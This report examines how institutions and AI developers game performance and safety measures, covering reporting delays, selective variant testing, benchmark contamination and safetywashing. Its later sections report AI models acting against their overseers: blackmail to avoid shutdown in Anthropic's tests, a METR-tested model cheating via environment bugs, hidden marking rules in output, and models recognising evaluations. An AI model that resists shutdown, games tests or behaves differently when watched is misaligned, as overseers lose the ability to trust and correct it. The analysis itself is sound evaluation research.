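Services could also improve their results in more respectable ways. They started the clock at different points, and a service that waited until it had established the caller's location and complaint recorded a shorter response time. Services also decided which calls were life-threatening. The share of emergency calls in that category ranged from under 10% to over 50%, a difference far too large for local health to explain. A service could therefore change its result by changing which calls counted, much as a developer can raise its share of releases with a safety report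 by changing what it counts as a release.

The eight-minute limit had no special medical meaning. An ambulance that could not arrive within eight minutes missed the target whether it took nine minutes or 20. Cutting one minute from an eight-and-a-half-minute journey did more to meet the target than cutting ten from a long one.

### Nursing homes that report on themselves

Since 2008 the US government has rated nursing homes from one to five stars. Part of the rating comes from state inspections. Another part comes from clinical records that the homes complete themselves, on matters such as falls, bedsores and the use of antipsychotic drugs.

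Sanghavi, Pan and Caudry (2020), in *Assessment of Nursing Home Reporting of Major Injury Falls*, checked nursing homes' fall reports against hospital bills. They identified 150,828 falls between 2011 and 2015 in which a resident was hurt badly enough to need hospital treatment. The homes had reported only 57.5% of them. Some of the omissions may have been clerical mistakes, but a home looks safer when it reports fewer falls, so it has little reason to find out why some are missing.

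An exception to a measure can become a loophole, as happened with antipsychotic drugs in nursing homes. Homes sometimes use these drugs to keep residents with dementia quiet, which raises their risk of death, so the government publishes the share of each home's residents who take them. The published figure excludes residents with schizophrenia, who may need the drugs, but the homes helped decide who qualified for this exception. The New York Times reported in *Phony Diagnoses Hide High Rates of Drugging at Nursing Homes* (2021) that the share of residents with a schizophrenia diagnosis had risen by 70% since 2012, to one in nine. In the general population it is about one in 150.

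The offsetting benefits look modest. Ho and colleagues cite a finding by Werner and others that report cards led patients to choose better-rated nursing homes, but only to a "minimal" extent. The government has since made some of the data harder to manipulate. It began using payroll records for staffing levels in 2018, and in 2023 it started auditing schizophrenia diagnoses and lowering the ratings of homes that got them wrong.

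### Reporting the results of clinical trials

Clinical trials are the closest comparison with AI safety evaluations because the law governs the publication of their results. Under a 2007 US law and the rules that put it into effect in 2017, whoever runs a trial of a drug or medical device must generally post the results on a public website within a year of finishing the main measurements. Violators can be fined more than $10,000 a day.

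DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, followed all 4,209 trials due to report results by September 2019. Sponsors had posted results on time for 1,722 (41%), late for 964, and not at all for the remaining 1,523. The law did put results from 2,686 trials in one searchable place, but compliance hadn't improved since the middle of 2018. The government had not fined anyone, and the Food and Drug Administration sent its first formal notice of noncompliance in April 2021.

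Most of this is noncompliance rather than gaming. Sponsors who missed the deadline faced no consequences, so they had no need to game it.

Selective reporting is easier to see in medical journals. In *COMPare* (2019), Goldacre and colleagues checked 67 trials in five leading journals against the outcomes that the researchers had said in advance they would measure. Only nine articles matched their plans. Together, the others left out 354 planned outcomes and added 357 new ones without saying so. Such articles mislead readers much as a developer does when it reports only its best scores. Goldacre and colleagues could count these changes only because the researchers had recorded their plans before they knew the results.

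### What the cases have in common

In four of the five fields, the people being assessed supplied at least some of the data. Restaurants didn't, but they knew the inspector and could argue. Using an outside inspector therefore only partly solves the problem, and a later experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, suggests that who chooses and pays the auditors matters a great deal.

A sharp threshold makes it obvious where a small change matters most. Results clustered just past the cutoff for both the A grade at 90 points and the eight-minute limit. Surgeons' death rates had no such cutoff, but surgeons still responded to the measure by changing which patients they treated. Replacing a pass mark with a continuous score removes the incentive to push results just past a cutoff, but a developer can still choose which models, tests or attempts to include.

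Checks were rare or late in every field, and researchers often discovered the gaming only because they had a second source of information that the people being assessed didn't control.

| Field | Who supplied the figures | What exposed the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | Inspectors, under pressure from owners | Changes in what a violation cost |
| Heart surgeons | Hospitals | Records of all elderly heart-attack patients |
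| Ambulances | Ambulance services | Inspections and the pattern of recorded times |
| Nursing homes | Nursing homes, except for inspections | Hospital bills |
| Clinical trials | Trial sponsors | A public register of trials and their plans |

AI has a few such sources. SecureBio reran its virology test on two OpenAI models in a harder format and found a difference that OpenAI's own results hadn't shown. But outsiders can do this only with access to the right version of the model. AI also has no public register of the tests that developers have started, so nobody can calculate for AI what DeVito and colleagues calculated for medicine.

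### Where the comparison with AI is weak

Researchers could see that restaurant scores clustered at 90 because they had thousands of inspections. A rating of nine AI developers has too few scores for that kind of statistical detection, but someone could read every system card closely, whereas a health department has too many kitchens to examine each one in that much detail.

Outcomes are also much harder to observe in AI. People die after heart surgery and fall in nursing homes often enough that a false record eventually conflicts with the facts. Most of the disasters that dangerous-capability evaluations are meant to help prevent have never happened. If a developer understates how much its model could help someone make a biological weapon, there may be no record like a hospital bill to reveal it until the harm is done. Gaming is therefore harder to catch in AI than in any of the five fields,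 which is a reason to rely more on checking how developers carry out their tests.

Reporting rules in medicine also depend on decades of agreement about how to run a trial. Hospitals that report deaths within 30 days of an operation are measuring the same thing, but two AI developers may use very different tests for "biological risk". Some of what looks like gaming in AI will therefore be honest disagreement about methods.

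These five cases are famous partly because something went wrong. Researchers are less likely to write about a measure that worked without problems for 20 years, so the cases can't show how often measures get gamed, or how much of their benefit usually remains when they are.

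## Disclosures that meet the requirement but tell the reader little

Like some people who run clinical trials, AI developers have published safety reports late and picked flattering results. They have also left out their methods. Outsiders can often document these practices but can seldom show that a developer meant to mislead.

### Missing and late system cards

In late March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it described as its most capable model yet, without a system card. In July 2023, Google and other companies had promised the White House a report on every major public release more powerful than the existing state of the art, and said the reports would include "the safety evaluations conducted". Google made a similar promise at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, according to *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025). A spokesperson told Nolan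 and Kahn on 2 April that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming".

Later that month Google published a six-page card, which Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called "meager". Google told Fortune that it was "inaccurate" to suggest it had broken a promise, and that it would publish a fuller report with the final version of the model. On 28 April, about five weeks after the release, it added a 17-page document on specific tests. According to TIME, Google concluded in the document that the model had made "significant" progress in hacking and other areas but wasn't yet dangerous.

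In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of violating the Seoul commitments (Nolan, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, 2025). A violation is hard to prove because the promises to report publicly set no deadline. Google could keep them by publishing at any time, even though people had already been choosing and using the model for weeks without the report.

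Google chose to launch the model before the report was ready. But the report, when it came, contained no obvious result that Google would have wanted to hide, which suggests that it was a low priority. There is stronger evidence that Google deliberately withheld information about outside testing. The report mentioned external testers without naming them, and Google at first didn't answer when journalists asked whether any government had tested the model. It later told TIME that it had shared the model with the UK AI Security Institute and with outside groups including Apollo Research. Google could have named these testers much earlier, unless its agreements with them prevented it.

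xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 with no system card at all. It hadn't made the White House promises, but it had signed the Seoul commitments. xAI didn't answer Fortune's questions about a card, as Nolan reported in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* (2025). Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, wrote on X that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. If he was right, xAI had results at launch and withheld them, which makes this the clearest deliberate omission of 2025. Nobody outside the company knows whether the results were bad or xAI just didn't think a card was worth the trouble.

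These companies have since changed their practice somewhat. xAI published a card for Grok 4 the following month, though in 2026 the Future of Life Institute still found "gaping holes" in its evaluations, including no data on whether its models can do AI research. Google published a model card and a safety framework report for a later flagship, Gemini 3 Pro. Meta, which critics had faulted for a short and thin report on Llama 4, now reports results with and without safeguards for its Muse Spark models. *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) compares recent releases and finds that most major models now come with some combination of benchmark results, safety evaluations and system cards. This is still much better than the record of the Chinese releases that SemiAnalysis counted.

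### Releases too minor to need a report

In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, though the model beat some of the company's existing models at programming. A spokesperson said it wouldn't get one because it was "not a frontier model".

This explanation fits the White House promises well. For the companies that signed in July 2023, including OpenAI, the promises covered only models "overall more powerful" than the current industry frontier. A developer whose models always came a close second would never have to report. The word "overall" could also exclude a model that was the best in the world at hacking but mediocre at everything else. The companies that signed in September got a somewhat stricter version, which compared each new model with the company's own best.

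OpenAI stated its reason publicly and had published system cards for more capable models, so there is little evidence that it classed GPT-4.1 as minor to hide something. But a developer that did want to hide a result could give the same reason, and outsiders couldn't check it without the missing tests.

Google promised a fuller report on Gemini 2.5 Pro with the model's "final version." If a developer can call a model unfinished while millions of people use it, it can postpone the report for as long as it likes. Such delays matter more to readers when releases are frequent. Shao (2026) reported in Fortune that Google released four small Gemini models, called Flash, in 106 days in 2026, the latest three weeks after its predecessor. At that pace, a report that took as long to appear as the 17-page document on Gemini 2.5 Pro would describe a model that Google had already replaced.

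### Use inside the company before any report

Developers may also use a model internally before announcing it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. In its latest index, the Future of Life Institute advises OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal use before its staff start using a model widely.

Some delay in reporting is reasonable because testers have to use a model to test it, and a report on a version that changes every few days would soon be wrong. This justifies giving a small team early access, but not letting thousands of employees use a model for daily work before anyone has assessed the risks. Developers' White House promise to publish reports covered only public releases, so a developer could use a model internally for months without publishing a report or breaking the promise.

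### Testing many variants and publishing one

The best-documented case of selective reporting in AI comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into a score for each model. A model with a 20-point lead over another should win about 53% of their matchups.

Developers could also test unreleased models on the site under false names. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, collected contests from January to March 2025 and traced the anonymous models to their makers. They found 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4's release, and ten from Google. Another 16 Meta variants appeared on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. The Arena published scores only for released models, so a developer could test many variants, release the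 one that scored highest and keep the other scores private.

Even if all the variants are equally good, the winner's score will be too high. Each score contains some random error, because only a limited number of people have voted, and the developer picks the variant with the luckiest error. Suppose the errors are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation s. The chance that all N errors fall below x standard deviations is Φ(x)ᴺ, where Φ(x) is the share of the bell curve below x. The largest error then averages

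s × ∫ x · N · φ(x) · Φ(x)ᴺ⁻¹ dx

where φ(x) is the height of the curve at x and the integral runs over all values of x. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small model to the Arena and got 95% confidence intervals of roughly ±20 points. That implies an s of about 10 points.

| Equally good variants tested | Average excess of the best score, in standard deviations | In Arena points |
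|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 |

As a check on the last row, Φ(x)²⁷ equals one half when x is about 1.95, so the luckiest of 27 identical variants would score at least 19 or 20 points too high about half the time.

A gap of about twenty points is a small difference in quality but can matter in a crowded ranking. Two identical copies of one model scored 1052 and 1069 on LMArena's leaderboard, and four other models ranked between them. A gap that large between identical models would arise by chance about a quarter of the time, which supports the claim in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that it is ordinary statistical noise. But a developer that can publish the higher of two noisy scores benefits from the noise.

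LMArena is right that the advantage fades. If a developer picks a variant after 1,000 votes and the released model then gets 2,000 more, the first 1,000 make up only a third of the total, so an excess of 20 points shrinks to about 7. LMArena estimates an advantage of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It also objected to a simulation in the paper, in which the size of the gain depends on how much Singh and colleagues assumed the variants differ. The paper also reports the result inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. Neither figure is a reliable estimate of what happened on the Arena.

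Real variants usually differ, so a developer that tests many of them can also find one that is truly better at winning votes. Singh and colleagues submitted two versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release. They scored 1097 and 1059, and nine other models scored between them. LMArena sees helping developers find their best models as a benefit of the site. But Willison (2025) points out in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that voters seem to favour bulleted lists and answers of a certain length. The winning variant may therefore only be better at pleasing voters.

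Singh and colleagues also had a stake in the dispute, because several of them worked at Cohere, a developer that had submitted its own models and felt the site was treating them unfairly. Singh and colleagues argued that only a few favoured companies knew about private testing, and they found no academic laboratory using it. LMArena replied that its policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit variants, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. The paper later appeared at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and the abstract on the NeurIPS website now attributes the 27 variants to "one provider" without naming Meta.

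LMArena promised to label a score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes come in, if the developer tested more than ten models in parallel. Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to publish every score and cap the number of private variants. Willison, a software developer and blogger, wanted at least a footnote on each leading model giving the number of variants its developer had tried and their scores. Such a footnote would take almost no effort and would let readers do the calculation above.

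Meta tested 27 variants deliberately, but choosing among several candidates is a normal part of building a model. The strongest evidence that Meta was trying to influence the ranking is that it released a different version of Llama 4 from the one that got the high score. Meta attributed the score to an experimental chat version in its announcement, so an attentive reader could have noticed the difference. Many people didn't, and the Arena partly apologised for letting it happen.

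The Arena ranks models by how much people like their answers, and its scores are not evidence about safety, but the same arithmetic applies to safety tests. The invented virology model described earlier scored 31%, with a confidence interval of 24% to 39%, so s is about 4 percentage points. If its developer ran the test ten times with fresh questions and published only the lowest score, the published score would average about 25%. The model would then look clearly worse than the experts, who scored 34%, even though a single test couldn't show that.

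There seems to be no comparable study of safety tests, so it's unclear how often developers do this with them. Singh and colleagues could count Meta's variants because the contests took place on a public website, but developers run most safety tests on their own computers. Developers also have less to gain, because a good safety score attracts much less attention than first place on a popular leaderboard. Releasing the safest of 27 variants may benefit users, but the published score will still overstate that variant's safety unless the developer tests it again.

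### Conclusions without methods or thresholds

A developer can publish a report on time and include every result without explaining why those results show that the model is safe. For example, none of the system cards that Reed and colleagues reviewed specified a result that would have changed the developer's conclusion.

Wan and colleagues also found that companies usually disclose that they ran evaluations but give too little detail for outsiders to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, so readers can't tell whether a model worked out the answers or remembered them. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), expert reviewers asked developers to explain in their model cards how each evaluation relates to a particular risk, including the evaluation's limitations.

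In *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, Samadi examines cards and safety reports from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta for missing steps in their explanations. A reader should be able to follow the argument from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the safeguards, and finally to the remaining risk. If a step is missing, the reader has to trust the company's judgement, even if the document is candid and detailed. Samadi judges the documents only by what they contain, so a developer with a sound argument that it never published would do badly.

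Campsie and colleagues note that OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its "most aligned model", roughly the one that best follows its developer's intentions. Suppose a model ignores its instructions in 5% of test runs, and its predecessor did so in 6%. Its developer could truthfully call it its most aligned model yet. But if customers gave it twice as many tasks as its predecessor, it would ignore its instructions more often in total. Comparisons between companies are even harder, because developers often test different things or run the same benchmark with different versions, tools and settings.

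A developer can leave something out without being vague if it says so. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for biological but not chemical risks because it prioritized biology. Readers may disagree with that choice, but they know the results don't cover chemical weapons.

Good evidence that the vagueness is deliberate is hard to find. The same system cards often contain alarming results that a developer trying to deceive readers would have cut. More likely, their writers already know why a result is reassuring, and nobody makes them explain it. Even so, companies benefit from vagueness, because critics can't easily dispute an argument that a company hasn't made.

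### Giving companies credit for promises

Researchers have also scored companies on whether they kept their White House and Seoul commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

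Four of the 30 indicators concern marking AI-generated images and sound so that people can recognise them. Wang and colleagues gave full marks on these to eight companies that made no models for generating images or sound. Those four points are 13% of the total, which equals Apple's entire score. Apple did make such models and got none of the four points. Leaving out the four indicators for every company lowers the average score from 53% to about 47%.

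All 16 companies also got a point for joining an information-sharing forum, because all had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Counting memberships would therefore suggest that the whole industry had kept its promise. Wang and colleagues found evidence that seven companies belonged to a forum that actually shared information on risks. Only two, OpenAI and Anthropic, had an arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government.

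The scores can also be too low. Wang and colleagues used only what the companies themselves had published, but just one of the eight commitments required them to publish anything. A company that kept a commitment without publishing evidence of it scored zero. This probably lowered the scores for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, from theft. Eleven companies scored zero on this and the average was about 17%, but companies have good reason not to publish details of their security that thieves could use.

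Vague promises are hard to score. The two people who independently scored each company disagreed on about a quarter of the 480 scores, partly because the promises were ambiguously worded. For example, the companies had promised to work on "protecting children", and Meta got the point for its partnerships with child safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms makes some child abuse impossible to detect. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company also did something that contradicted it. This treats every company the same, but rewards those that announce programmes, whatever else they do.

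The existence of a safety framework alone shows very little. At the Seoul summit, 16 companies agreed to publish one, and four more joined later. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, also checked the content and found that most of the original 16, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not met all their commitments. That is a strict standard, since a company fails if it misses one item.

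*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes a promise by G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, to "publish internal reports" with detailed results of its capability evaluations. G42 will share these reports with its governance board and executives. A grader looking for the word "publish" might award a point, although the public would not see the reports. The wording may just be careless, since G42's framework openly names the people who will get them.

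### Pause pledges that developers weakened

A company can also get credit for a promise and later weaken it, as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta did with their pledges to pause development. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute's reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. This might have affected how harshly they graded the change, but anyone can confirm the change itself by comparing the old and new policies.

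The original version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, committed the company to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. The third version, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic mainly argued that a pause by one company could make the world less safe. If careful developers stopped and others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would determine how fast AI advances, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic also said that it often couldn't tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that a single company couldn't realistically meet the policy's strictest requirements. The company now promises less, but it partly replaced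 the pledge with regular reports on the risks of its models, so readers may learn more about those risks.

The argument about competitors is reasonable, but Anthropic could have made it just as well in 2023, when it made the pledge. A promise to pause is useful mainly because it holds even when competition makes pausing difficult. People who trusted Anthropic because of the pledge were relying on a commitment that lasted only until it became inconvenient. Still, the company revised its policy in public, which was better than keeping the pledge on paper and ignoring it.

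The newer statements are harder to test. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, agreed to stop at the same time under identical, verifiable terms. The Future of Life Institute notes that the companies didn't define what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. No outsider could show that a company had broken such a commitment, so it shouldn't earn much credit in a rating.

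### Speed, security and unsettled methods

Most of these cases have at least one innocent explanation. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Nolan and Kahn that companies are under more pressure than before to move faster than their competitors. A safety team that finishes its tests the night before a launch can't publish a careful report the next morning. Time pressure explains late reports better than vague ones, since the team already has the scores and knows how it got them. If time pressure were the whole explanation, alarming reports would be no later than reassuring ones. There are too few late reports to check this, and outsiders don't know when the developers had their results.

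Security is a good reason to withhold some details. The Seoul commitments let companies keep information private if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit", but each company decides for itself what is disproportionate. Wang and colleagues found that at least one company had disclosed something on every indicator for protecting model weights, so the others could probably have revealed more without helping thieves. Naming outside testers or giving the date of a test also seems unlikely to put anyone in danger.

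Safety evaluation methods are unsettled, so two honest developers may run different tests and set different thresholds. That doesn't explain why a developer would withhold its methods and thresholds, which readers need even more when every developer tests differently.

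## Better safety scores without better safety

A developer that publishes its results on time, in full and with its methods can still mislead readers if it got a good score without making the model safer. Much of the evidence that this happens comes from tests of ability, such as programming tests, but researchers have begun to find the same problems in safety tests.

### Training towards the test

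*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) distinguishes two ways training can inflate a score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. A developer can train the model on similar questions and have it practise the answer format, or the benchmark questions themselves can get into the training data, so that the model recalls the answers.

A small amount of leaked test material raises scores substantially. In one experiment in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a model trained on 15,000 ordinary examples averaged 42% on six tests. A second copy, trained on 10,000 ordinary examples and three repetitions of the tests, averaged 53%. A third, trained on 1.2 million ordinary examples, averaged 61%. Training on the leaked tests produced more than half the improvement gained from 80 times as much ordinary data.

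Researchers can expose this by changing the questions. MaxxBench alters the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks and updates the correct solutions to match. On the altered tasks, the score of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and that of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. Some of the drop may be because the altered tasks are harder. On another programming test, Kimi K3.1 Pro's output included hidden marking rules that weren't in its instructions, which is harder to explain innocently. An automatic judge found this on nine of 63 tasks, compared with one for the previous model.

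The most direct evidence comes from Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, which answered one question from a programming test and then wrote out the next ones word for word, including their solutions and a spelling mistake. Over many such runs it reproduced 96% of the test. When *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* marked every reproduced question across 20 tests as wrong, the model's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last among four models. This correction is harsh, because the model may be able to solve some of the questions it memorised, but nobody can tell from the original score how many.

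*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) ran a similar test on ten safety filters, using published prompts and 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, which had the best overall score, classified 91.0% of the published prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. The accuracy of IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell by only 6.5 points. Young suspects that some filters had been trained on the published prompts. However, many of the new prompts disguised a harmful request as business or research, so they may also have been harder to spot. Either way, a customer who saw only the 91.0% score would greatly overestimate how well Qwen3Guard-8B protects against unfamiliar attacks.

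### A perfect score on the blackmail test

Anthropic has published an unusually clear case involving its own models, which it placed in fictional workplaces where they could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score.

In a longer technical post with the same title, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe first training a model on examples of good behaviour in thousands of generated scenarios much like the test. Its average rate of misbehaviour on three tests fell from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the model also explained its ethical reasons reduced the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of them reduced it to about 1%. Yet this kind of training didn't reduce misbehaviour in a broader automated audit that used other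 situations.

The team then tried examples in which the model advises a user facing an ethical dilemma. This produced the same improvement on the tests with about 1/28 of the data, and the model also did better in the broader audit. Two models can therefore have the same score on the blackmail test even though one is considerably safer.

Kutasov and colleagues say that Anthropic trained only two released models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on scenarios like those in the test. Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. Haiku 4.5's perfect score is weaker evidence of safety than the same score from a later model, but readers can't know this unless they are told about the training. Even if a model was not trained on such scenarios, a good score covers only the behaviour in the test. A later post on Anthropic's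 alignment blog describes new simulations in which AI agents altered records or hid a change to code.

### Tests that stop too early

A low score on a test for a dangerous ability is reassuring, so weak elicitation makes a model look safer. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out that many such tests assume that if the testers can't get a model to do something, the model can't do it.

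One simple way to weaken a test is to end it early. Testers usually limit how many tokens (fragments of words) a model may process in one attempt. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, reported in March 2026 that modest limits make models look worse at hacking than they are. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) describes simulated attacks in which raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. That improvement required more money but no extra skill from the person running the model. A developer could truthfully publish the lower result and state the limit, and few readers would know how much difference the limit made.

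Low token limits hide the most worrying abilities in particular, because long tasks need disproportionately many tokens. AISI compared 289 programming and hacking tasks, and The Decoder reports that an AI agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person one minute, millions for a one-hour task, and billions for a one-week task. A limit of 2.5 million tokens would therefore cut off many attempts at tasks much longer than an hour.

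Even a generous token limit leaves doubt about what a model can do. When AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview with 100 million tokens per attempt, the model was still improving as it reached the limit. It also failed to complete a simulated attack on industrial control equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office network that came first, so the test showed little about whether it could attack the equipment itself. A developer could still have reported this as a failure to attack industrial systems, which would sound reassuring.

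More tokens don't always help. On a medical test, every model stopped improving within the standard limit. The gains are largest where a model can check its own work, such as by running a program, so a low limit distorts hacking results more than results on a written biology test. High limits are also expensive, and MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes AISI's warning that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive." Evaluators can partly address this by measuring the cost per success at several limits. AISI found that this cost falls as the limit increases, then rises because the extra tokens go to attempts that have already failed. The limit with the lowest cost per success is a sensible guide to what an attacker on a budget would use, though a government could afford to go well past it.

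How much effort testers need to put into drawing out a model's abilities depends on the danger. To judge whether criminals could misuse a model, testers need to get at least as much out of it as criminals would, and the developer can help by giving them a version without safety training. To judge whether a model could cause harm on its own, testers have to find the limit of its ability, and Barnett and Thiergart see no clear way for testers to show that they have found it. Barnett and Thiergart want developers to publish and justify assumptions like these, which would at least let outsiders dispute them.

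### One model, three time horizons

The rule for scoring an attempt can affect the result more than the effort behind the attempt. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its time horizon, which is the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task didn't allow. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up, and calculated the result in three ways.

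| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR didn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Counting it as failure assumes the model couldn't have done the task honestly, although it may just have taken a shortcut. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data on several of the longest tasks, which is why that interval is so wide.

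A time horizon measures ability rather than safety, but developers use ability results to decide whether a model is dangerous. Here, a developer could have quoted 11 hours to a regulator and 270 hours to a customer without saying anything false. METR avoided this by publishing all three figures. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the general trend that the model was not far beyond its competitors.

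### Scores that track something else

A score can also rise because the model has become more capable in general. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, were the first to measure this across many safety tests. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen or so ability tests and calculated the single weighted combination of those scores that varied most from model to model. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, so they used it as a measure of each model's general ability. They then checked whether each safety test ranked the models in the same order, using Spearman's rank correlation:

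ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. For example, if a safety test ranks five models in order of ability but swaps the third and fourth, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.9, or 90%.

| Safety test | What a high score is supposed to show | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Sound everyday moral judgement | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Not repeating common misconceptions | 81% |
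| MT-Bench | Answers that people prefer | 79% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Little stereotyping | 29% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Little harm or power-seeking in text games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not just agreeing with the user | −67% |

For comparison, the ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. By that standard, ETHICS and TruthfulQA mostly measure ability. The last row means that more capable models were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear.

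How closely a safety score tracks a model's accuracy depends on the scoring formula as well as the questions. For example, a well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% sure. Ren and colleagues scored calibration with two common formulas. One score had a 20% correlation with accuracy, and the other had a 95% correlation because it also rewards correct answers.

A safety test can still be useful if its scores correlate highly with capability. More capable models may really repeat fewer misconceptions, and companies that spend more on capability may also spend more on safety. But a developer that has only made its model bigger can advertise the higher score as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing" and say people can exploit the confusion "intentionally or not".

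In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 tests and found that safety tests with the same stated subject often ranked models quite differently. A developer can therefore choose to report only the test on which its model does best. Accuracy on BBQ, a test of bias, correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests, yet it is often the only bias result reported in recent commercial releases.

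Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined tests for AI agents. One of them, R-Judge, shows a model records of what an agent did and asks whether each is unsafe. Its headline score, F1, combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches). If a share π of the records is unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of π and a recall of 1, so

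F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that labels every record unsafe gets an F1 score of 0.69. Five of 21 real models scored lower, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. A safety test that gives full marks for refusing everything has the same flaw. Averaging a model's accuracy on safe records with its accuracy on unsafe ones fixes this, because the program would then score only 0.5.

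Wang and colleagues also show why correlations from small samples call for caution. With seven models, doing well on part of R-Judge seemed to go with doing badly on a test of harmful tasks (ρ = −0.64), but the relationship disappeared with 18 models (ρ = 0.02). Their study is exploratory and ran each model once per test, so its exact figures may also change with more testing.

### Models that recognise a test

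A published safety result may not predict how a model behaves in ordinary use if the model can tell when it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured how well models could tell tests from real conversations. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and people scored 0.92. In Anthropic's automated audits, Claude Sonnet 4.5 said that it might be in a test in about 13% of transcripts. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026 but didn't publish a rate.

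Suppose a model recognises a share r of its tests and always behaves well in those. In situations that it takes to be real, it misbehaves at a rate m. The published rate is then

(1 − r) × m

If r, the share of tests a model recognises, is 13%, a published rate of unsafe behaviour of 2% means a true rate of about 2.3%, which is a negligible difference. If r is 80%, the true rate is 10%. Readers can't make this correction themselves, partly because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so the 13% is probably too low. A model may also behave the same way when it recognises a test, in which case no correction is needed.

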